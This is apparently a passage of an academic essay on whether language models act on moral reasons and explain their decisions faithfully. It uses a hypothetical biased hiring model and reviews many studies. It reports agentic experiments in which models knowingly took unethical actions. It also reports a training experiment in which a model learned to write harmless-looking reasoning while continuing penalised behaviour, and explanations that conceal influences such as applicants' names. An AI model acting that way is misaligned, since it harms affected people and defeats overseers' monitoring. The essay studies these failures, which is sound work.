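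Even so, the test could show whether the hiring model's fairness is robust. Researchers could remove the names from the files but leave in the postcodes, or add a note from a manager who prefers "local" people, and see whether the model still treated equal records equally. If it did, they would still have to find out whether it took an applicant's name to be a bad reason for rejecting her or had only learned that unequal treatment earned it a low score.

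## Whether current models act on moral reasons

Any current language model could probably give good reasons for ignoring an applicant's name, whether or not those reasons affect its decisions. If asked why names should not count, the hiring model might say that a name has no bearing on how someone does a job, and that equal records deserve equal treatment. A manager would take this answer as a good sign from a new recruit. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of text in which people give each other reasons, so a model would be likely to give the same answer even if it did not act on it. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people used to ask for someone's reasons to find out whether they could hold that person to account, and that language models can imitate the giving of reasons.

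### How much a good answer tells us

Suppose, for illustration, that moral reasons guide 200 of every 1,000 models, and that 95% of those models and 90% of the others would explain well why names should not count. Then 190 reason-guided models and 720 others would give a good explanation. A good explanation therefore raises the chance that moral reasons guide a model only from 20% to about 21% (190 in 910).

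A better test is one that models not guided by reasons usually fail. We could change relevant and irrelevant details in the applicants' files and check whether the model's decisions change only when they should. Suppose 80% of the reason-guided models pass this test, but only 10% of the others do.

| Result (invented numbers) | Reason-guided models, out of 200 | Other models, out of 800 | Chance that moral reasons guide a model with this result |
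|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a good explanation | 190 | 720 | 21% |
| Passes the test | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Fails the test | 40 | 720 | 5% |

The explanation is weak evidence because both kinds of model produce it about equally often, though it may be more impressive than the test result. Levy similarly worried that the prisoners who sorted moral wrongs from conventional ones could do well by predicting what other people would say.

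### Competence and performance

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense involves recognizing those considerations and responding to them. It does not require self-knowledge, since a model could be competent without being able to identify which considerations had led to its output.

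*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. We explain a woman's fluent French by supposing that she knows French. Haas and colleagues doubt that we can explain a model's good moral answers in the same way, because of what they call the facsimile problem. The model may be reasoning about the case, or it may be reproducing patterns from its training data that look like reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect.

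Haas and colleagues propose tests that an imitation should find hard to pass:

- Ask new questions. Models have already met the standard dilemmas, along with what experts wrote about them, so researchers need unfamiliar cases in which a model can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear.
- Ask the same question in different words and formats. Models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when they had to answer briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.
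- Vary the details, including some that don't matter. Lying to your husband is easier to justify if you are planning his surprise party, but not if it happens to be a Tuesday.

Moral norms also differ between cultures, so Haas and colleagues think researchers may need different tests for different places. May does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

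The word "facsimile" can make the problem seem harder than it is. A model that handled unfamiliar cases well, however researchers worded them, could not simply be repeating old answers. It might still be using a way of reasoning it had learned from people, but a student who has learned to think about ethics from a good teacher does the same.

### Listing what matters

One large test of moral reasoning, *MoReBench* (2025), contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a list of criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as mentioning a particular person's interests. Even strong models scored only about 60 to 75% on the analyses they wrote.

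Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list everything that mattered, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis doesn't mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models' lists covered between 83.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 89.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of what the philosophers had listed. The same models' analyses had scored between 68% and 72%.

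Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. When they used models to rewrite these criteria, the average score for analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The increase supports their view that critics have overstated the models' failures, but is weaker evidence than the lists, because loosening the criteria would tend to raise anyone's score.

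However, small models did almost as well at writing lists. LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, though its analyses scored only 54.4%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know a lot about morality. They may be right, but then the lists have the same weakness as the explanation in the invented example. If nearly every model can write a good list, a good list is little evidence of which models, if any, act on what is in it.

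The lists are relevant to moral understanding, because someone who understands why a lie was wrong can pick out the features that made it wrong, and the models seem good at this. They are less relevant to recognition, because a model that writes a marking scheme isn't deciding what to do. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

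Written dilemmas also make the model's task easier. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests highlight the morally relevant features, and that researchers rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. According to Zhu and Lazar, the same study found that under favourable conditions people rated models' moral reasoning at least as highly as human reasoning. But Kilov and colleagues also found that models struggled to pick out the relevant features among irrelevant details. A real job application is more like the second case, since nobody has marked which details are relevant.

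Others defend the models on similar grounds to Zhu and Lazar. RIET Lab tested how well twelve frontier models apply moral principles and attributed much of their low scores to the answer format and the framing of the task. An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. These defenders may well be right about reasoning, but good moral reasoning doesn't show which reasons a model acts on. The envious manager could also have written an excellent essay on fair dismissal, and we could not have learned from it why she dismissed her rival.

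### Whether choices fit the reasons given

To go beyond models' explanations, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared them with the models' choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They then used language models to sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment and serving one's own interests, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. About 86% of the answers were in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human reasoning.

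The reasons that models gave were usually in line with the actions they chose, with an association of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. But some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined high-minded arguments with choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage, which Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling". This was least common in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

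This bears on whether models recognize moral reasons, because if a model argues from human dignity but chooses as though only the rules mattered, we have some reason to doubt that it was treating dignity as a reason. But a choice does not clearly belong to any of Kohlberg's stages, since the stages classify reasons and people can make the same choice for very different reasons. The man might steal the drug because he thinks life matters more than property, or because he doesn't want to be left alone.

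Kasat and colleagues also argue that models can't really be reasoning about the six dilemmas, because each model's answers stay at nearly the same stage in all of them. But a thoughtful person could appeal to principles in every case and still reach a different conclusion about theft than about lying. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally lies behind such talk, though they acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot prove this.

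### Changes that should make no difference

Suppose a model judges that breaking a promise is worse than telling a lie, that telling a lie is worse than humiliating someone, and that humiliating someone is worse than breaking a promise. It might defend each judgement well, but the judgements are not transitive, so no ranking of the three wrongs fits them all.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such failures in a study from November 2026. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs, each of which violated a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of these choices, at six levels of severity and with the options in two different orders. This made 60 sets in total, with the following results:

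- In 36 sets, there was a ranking that the model followed at least half the time for every pair.
- In only 8 sets did the model follow a ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. Six of these came from GPT-5.2.
- In 26 of the 30 cases where the researchers could compare the two orders, reversing the options changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one.

The order effect is the clearest failure of responsiveness, since mentioning an act first does not make it worse. The study provides less evidence about recognition, because a person can see that disloyalty and unfairness both count against an act without having a settled view about which is worse. Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices also change with the order of the options. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and looked only at the first token of each answer, so the models might do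 better if they could work through the question first.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averages can hide these failures. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had neat and very similar rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. For example, a model might call disloyalty worse than unfairness 90% of the time when disloyalty comes first, but only 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild but stable preference even though the model's usual verdict depends on the order.

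The hiring model might have a related problem. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept a dilemma and a person's demographic group the same but changed how the model learned about the group. Models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to infer the group than when a label stated it. This happened even when they inferred it correctly. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that models are fairer when a case looks like a fairness test. The average effect is small, but it is a failure of responsiveness, because discrimination is just as wrong when the person's group is inferred. A hiring model can infer an applicant's group from a name, so a company that tests its model only on files that state the group could miss bias that affects real applicants.

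### What models do when they can act

All these studies asked models what they thought about a situation or what they would choose in it. But models increasingly work as agents that can send emails, run programs and take other actions, and what an agent does may not match what it writes about a dilemma. The same is true of people. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that people's moral opinions about eating meat are only weakly related to how much meat they eat.

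Researchers can make a question sound more like a decision. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares answers to "Is it right to report?" with answers to "Do you report?", but the second answer is still only a statement about what the model would do. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model what someone else should do in a situation, then puts the model in a matching situation as an agent and logs its action. Any difference between the two is a gap between the model's judgement and its conduct. The study concludes that whether a model acts on its judgement depends on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text.

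Some of these gaps are alarming. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. The models had harmless business goals and had scored well on ordinary safety tests, but some of them misbehaved when their goals conflicted with other things. In some runs, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it.

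These models may have recognised the moral reason and acted against it, just as Anna saw that her promise was a reason not to go to the concert and went anyway. But the comparison works only if their acknowledgement of wrongdoing was more than words, and we can't establish that from a transcript alone.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested responsiveness more directly. In their study, from September 2026, nine models faced three simulated jobs, each leading to a single decision:

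- A monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to act now.
- A technical-support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data policy, or just provide a link, as its instructions prefer.

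The researchers worded each scenario five ways and gave each wording five levels of stakes. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. If a model responds to moral reasons, its decisions should change with the stakes but not with the wording.

Libert and colleagues measured the effect of the stakes by dividing the overall change in how often a model acted by the sum of the sizes of the changes at each step. Suppose a model acts in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs as the stakes rise. The overall change and the sum are both 80 points, so the score is 1. If the rates are instead 10%, 50%, 30%, 70% and 90%, the sum is 120 points and the score is 0.67. The actual measure also corrects for chance. The score was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario.

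A model that ignores the stakes completely also scores 1, so this is not strong evidence of responsiveness. Several smaller models did what the engineer asked however small the leak was. Better evidence comes from cases where decisions changed a lot in a sensible direction. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was insignificant, and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

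The effects of wording were much worse. In one scenario, with the stakes held fixed, Claude Sonnet acted almost always under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest shift caused by wording was more than 50 points.

The researchers also added facts that settled what the agent should do. In one case, the customer asked to read the data policy online, and the legal team warned that the company's internal documents contained errors. Claude Sonnet still chose to give the details itself. GPT-5.4 was erratic in this scenario without such facts, but always made the right choice with them. A model can therefore respond to one sort of reason and be unreliable with another.

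Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents are not yet "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". That seems too strong for a model whose average behaviour follows the customer's interests so closely. They also say that their data fit two explanations. The model may have a stable way of deciding that the wording interferes with, or it may have no stable way of deciding, and depending on the wording is just how it decides. On the first explanation, the model is a bit like a person who sees what matters but is very easily distracted. On the second, it is hard to say that the model has a view about the customer at all.

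How people run a model also affects its behavior. Developers can adjust its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. In a separate test, Libert and colleagues gave models an opportunity for insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 took it in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and in 53.3% at a moderate one, while GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every temperature. The same weights can therefore behave much better in one setup than in another, which is another reason not to treat the weights alone as the responsible agent.

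### The case that models already respond to reasons

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models already have weak reasons-responsiveness, meaning that in at least some possible situations they would see a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, if a friend asks your opinion of their mediocre novel, you can't be both completely honest and completely encouraging. Sekatskaya thinks no fixed rule could handle all such cases, so a model that handles them well must be keeping track of people's reasons. She then asks why a model that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

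She is probably right that models are weakly responsive by her definition, at least if we can infer recognition from behaviour. Claude Sonnet recommended the cheap upgrade but not the expensive one, and the obvious explanation is that the cost to the customer changed its recommendation. Someone who thinks recognition requires feeling, or thoughts with a meaning of their own, would reject this inference, but they would need a reason that doesn't also apply to a person who behaved the same way.

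Responding to a user's reasons is different from responding to moral reasons. If a manager at the hiring company says he prefers "local" people, a model that keeps track of his reasons may reject the applicant because of her name. To respond to moral reasons, it would have to give weight to her claim to fair treatment even though the manager doesn't care about it.

Weak responsiveness is also not enough for guidance control, according to Fischer and Ravizza, who require the reasons an agent recognises to form an understandable pattern. A model that protects a customer's pension when a case is worded one way but not another would fail this test, as would the woman in McKenna's example who would refuse help over a Yankees cap.

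The applicant's resentment depends on the hiring model having held something against her. If the model rejects foreign names however the company words its instructions, she can at least say that it held her name against her. But if a trivial change to that wording would have got her an interview, it is much harder to find any attitude towards her that she could resent.

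## Whether models' explanations name what moved them

If the hiring model's explanation cites a one-year gap in the applicant's employment, it implies that she would have had a better chance without the gap. Anyone who can run the model can check this by filling in the missing year and running the file again. They can then restore the gap and change something the explanation didn't cite, such as her name. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes the general test, which is to change whatever the model's reasoning treated as decisive and see whether the new answer matches what that reasoning implies.

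One run of each version is not enough, because a model can give different answers to identical files. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations often fail to account for this. Suppose the company runs each version 100 times.

| Version of the file (invented numbers) | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with a foreign name and a one-year gap | 98 |
| Gap filled in | 97 |
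| Different hobby | 97 |
| Different name | 4 |

Filling the gap has no more effect than changing a hobby, which should not matter. Changing the name prevents 94 rejections. The explanation doesn't match what drives the decision, so it is not a faithful self-report.

Real results can be harder to interpret. If filling the gap had reduced rejections to 10, both the gap and the name would have mattered, because the model would be penalizing gaps only in applicants with foreign names. An explanation that cited only the gap would then be true, but it would omit the name's role, which is what the applicant could complain about.

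The test shows what made a difference, but not whether the model took it as a reason. Either way, an explanation that cites only the gap is wrong about what made the difference.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues made tests of this kind well known in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B on new questions even when it was wrong, and defended the choice with detailed reasoning that never mentioned the pattern (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

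Job applications don't usually contain planted hints, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for more ordinary influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to reason about a résumé and decide whether to interview the candidate. They then compared versions of the same résumé that differed in, say, the first name. A feature counted as an unmentioned influence if it met two conditions:

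- It shifted the model's decisions by more than chance would explain.
- Among pairs of résumés where the decision changed, the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30%.

Five of the models favoured women in this way, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers found similar effects in loan decisions. In one case, a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. It described the applicant's level of debt as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, but said good credit outweighed the same debt when it approved it. The envious manager similarly cited her rival's figures.

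Models aren't always biased toward the same gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries 1 to 3% higher when a résumé had a male name, pronouns and descriptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a bias toward women in models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on Japanese résumés. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated almost all of the bias.

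*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models can also infer a candidate's group from subtler details, such as a college affiliation, without any sign of this in their reasoning. When the researchers neutralised the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, the bias fell below 2.5%, which suggests that those patterns had been affecting the decisions.

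These biases are much smaller than the hiring model's. A shift of five points leaves most decisions unchanged, so an explanation that doesn't mention the name may be right about most candidates. But a rejected candidate can't tell from the explanation whether her name changed the decision.

An explanation can also mention a factor without acknowledging that it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such disclaimers as citing the feature. But if an applicant's name influenced an officer's decision and he says "I noticed her name, but it made no difference," he has not told us what moved him.

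### Supplying the missing fact

Models often explain a rejection by naming something the option lacks. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such explanations by supplying the missing fact, as one might fill the gap in the applicant's employment. The tests used small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

In one example, a model had to choose between films according to when their directors died. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, explaining that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a false sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

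Over many such questions, the relevant sentence changed the choice more often than the irrelevant one in one of three sets of runs. In that set, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The other two sets showed no reliable difference.

The strongest effect came from where a sentence was added, regardless of what it said. In one set of runs, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to change the model's choice when Rastogi added it to the option the model had just rejected than to one it hadn't mentioned. Perhaps the rejected option was the model's second choice, so it took less to change the result, though a small check on one model did not support this. In about 32% of specific complaints, the fact that the model called missing was actually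 there.

### Explanations that help an observer

A test that looks only for failures, such as unmentioned influences, can't show how much an explanation gets right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease. An observer, which is another model, sees this answer and has to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It makes one prediction without seeing the first model's explanation and another after seeing it. The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

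gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and found gains of 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the start of 2026, though companies have since released stronger ones.

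So the explanations contained information about what the models would do. But 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

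Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was only 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. This is discouraging because moral decisions are the ones people most want to blame or praise someone for. However, there was little sign that the explanations concealed prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more misleading about the effects of race and sex than about those of other features.

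Mayne and colleagues also gave the observers explanations from other models that had reached the same answer. A model's own explanations helped slightly more, with gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This may be because a model tends to weigh the same case the same way each time, even if it has no record of its first decision.

### Larger models

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully. It tested ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, for example by judging whether a film review was positive, and then tried to change its own verdict by editing the text as little as possible. If the verdict changed, the edit counted as faithful. Each doubling in model size added 12 percentage points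 to the share of faithful edits.

This trend cannot continue for long because no model can score above 100%. At this rate, the six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters would add 72 points. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the open Qwen 3 models, but saw no clear trend among the closed models.

It is also doubtful that the test measures self-knowledge. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" in a film review will probably change the model's verdict, but it would change almost any reader's verdict too. Larger models may simply be better at editing reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when a model first had to identify the key evidence for its verdict, its edits matched human judgements about that evidence more closely but changed its verdict less often, which made them less faithful as explanations.

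### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied stranger, less predictable behaviour than classifying reviews and patients in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and used another model to find unexpected responses and investigate them by editing the prompts.

For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number generator in 26 of 30 runs. The program's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

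The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15 points, and left out the cases in between. The claim about renaming the inputs counts as true because the error rate fell by 83 points.

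They then asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Before training, the models were poor at this. When the edit removed a planted hint, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one usually answered no, whether or not the hint had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues then trained each model on more than 36,000 claims about its own behaviour. The training did not target planted hints, but both models got better at judging their effect. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the reported error rates. It also includes results for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outsider.

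| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Since half the claims were true, a model could score 50% by always giving the same answer. After training, the models beat the outsider in only one of the four comparisons. They also improved on new examples of the unexpected behaviours, where they did about as well as Opus.

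A model trained to predict its own behaviour might do well because it has privileged access to its own states, or because it has learned how it tends to behave, as an outsider could. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, and then trained both on identical data about Llama. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

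This is evidence against privileged access, but only in two small models. Belinda Li and colleagues found such an advantage in the same two models when they tested only the effects of planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that models may need more training data to show an advantage on a wider range of behaviours. By contrast, people did better than outside observers in the experiments with rental homes and films.

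Models did worse when they had to explain a behaviour in their own words. Before training, their explanations did not help observers predict the effects of edits. After training, they helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne's results were better because those models classified cases with clearly listed features. People showed the same difference, doing well with the rental homes and badly with the stockings.

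### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and colleagues also found a case much like the stockings in this kind of reasoning, which people might naturally trust more than an explanation written afterwards because the answer can depend on it. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4.

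Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning, often called chain of thought, isn't enough to explain what a model did. They hold that a faithful explanation has to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer. If we could replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, that step doesn't help explain it.

They think failures are likely because a model carries out many computations in parallel but writes its reasoning as a single sequence of steps. For example, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a memorised table of approximate sums with other calculations. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

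This shows that the model described its method incorrectly, but it matters less for self-knowledge of reasons. People can't report what their neurons do when they add two numbers, and nobody thinks they have to in order to be responsible. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation can leave out most of the computation. The unmentioned names and hints matter more, because an applicant or a user would want to know about their influence.

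One reply is that a model may be unable to solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The written reasoning then helps produce the answer, and Barez and colleagues accept that it may be more faithful in such cases. However, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can leave out other influences. Deciding whether to interview someone also may not be hard enough to require written steps.

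Another reply is that people rationalise too, so expecting more of models is unfair. Barez and colleagues answer that we can cross-examine people using independent evidence, that training can teach models to hide what drives them, and that we may inspect the inside of a model in ways we may not inspect a person. These are good reasons to check a model's reasoning before relying on it in a hospital, but they don't show that a machine would need more self-knowledge than a person to be responsible.

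### Training models to be faithful

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to teach two 8-billion-parameter models to say what had influenced them. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether this changed the model's answer. During training, they rewarded the models for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between what had influenced a model and what it mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

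Some of this improvement may not be real. Before the training began, the researchers worked out what influenced each model's decisions, but the training may have changed those decisions as well as the explanations.

They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but still rarely mentioned the influence when they explained their answers. They had gained something like an ability to identify the influence, but did not use it unless asked about the influence directly. A company that wants to know whether the name affected a model's answer may therefore do better to ask about the name than to ask for an explanation.

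This kind of training transfers poorly to other influences. When Cheah and colleagues trained models on inserted words and tested them on hints about what the user believed, one model reached a correlation of only 0.18 and the other showed no transfer. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method developed by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. A hiring model that had learned to mention the influence of applicants' names might still fail to mention the influence of their postcodes.

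Training can also make explanations less honest. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that penalised a model during training when its written reasoning looked suspicious. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the behaviour the researchers were trying to prevent. A company that penalised its hiring model for mentioning names might get the same result.

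Current models seem to have some accurate but patchy information about what moves them. Their explanations are more useful when the relevant features are explicit, and can be badly wrong about influences such as the order of a list. The evidence that models predict their own behaviour no better than a trained outsider comes from small models, and may not apply to the strongest ones. But accuracy alone would not give a model knowledge of its own reasons, because its explanation might be right only by luck, like that of the officer who, after a course on bias, blamed every rejection on the name.

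## Whether accurate self-reports come from access to internal states

Suppose the company audits its hiring model, finds the bias, and adds a line to the model's instructions: "You tend to reject applicants with foreign names." When an applicant asks about a rejection, the model now cites the name, and it is usually right. But if engineers later removed the bias and forgot to delete the line, the model would still cite the name. Its earlier explanations would have been accurate, but they would have come from the added line rather than from access to how it made its decisions, and anyone who had read the audit could have given them.

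### Three tests beyond accuracy

To find out where accurate self-reports come from, researchers look for at least three further things:

- Grounding: the process that a report describes also produces the report, so changing the process would change the report.
- Privileged access: the model has information about itself that an equally informed outsider would lack.
- Second-order computation: the model represents its own state as a state. It represents not just that the name is foreign, but that it is giving weight to the name.

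An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The explanations that depend on the added line are neither grounded nor privileged, though they might be second-order if the model represents the tendency as its own. A model that noticed the bias by reading a log of its past decisions would give a grounded explanation, since removing the bias would change the log, but not a privileged one, since an outsider with the same log could do equally well.

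Privileged access doesn't guarantee second-order computation either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses models that predict features of their own answers. Asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, a model could silently work out the answer and check the first letter. An outsider couldn't do this, but the model would be doing it without representing anything about how it answers.

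### Training models to have hidden preferences

A model can often guess the reasons for its choices from common sense, such as the fact that most people like large kitchens and dislike noise. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made such guesses useless by giving models random preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between apartments, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each choice involved five features, and each feature had a random weight between -100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of each character's choices during training, but never the weights.

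The researchers then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights they were actually using. These correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and -0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the preferences.

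A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so the reports were informative but far from exact. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that people achieved when choosing between rental homes. The training also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not chosen.

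The models couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because each report came in a new conversation. Singh and colleagues consider this the best-controlled positive result of its kind. But whether it shows privileged access depends on what evidence we let an outside observer use, since someone who had studied the 50 training choices for Macbeth could also estimate his weights.

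It is also unclear whether the reports were grounded. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught the models to describe themselves that way. A model would then have one piece of information guiding its choices and another guiding its reports. The two would match because they came from the same training, but changing one would not change the other.

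### Looking for a shared source

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models to see whether their choices and reports had a common source. They repeated the training on an open model, Qwen3-32B, and saved copies of the model along the way. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights.

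After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices already correlated with the random preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation between choices and preferences had risen to 0.92, and the correlation between reports and choices had jumped to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become similarly accurate. For two of them, the final correlation between reports and choices was negative, which the researchers could not explain.

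They then compared the early and late copies. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 64 in this case. The researchers switched off the adapter in some layers and left it on in others, and found that the late copy relied on layers five or six places earlier than the early copy did. They suggest that its reports became accurate because it now stored the preferences early enough that its existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them.

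If so, forcing a model to store preferences early should improve its reports. The researchers tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose but not to report. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

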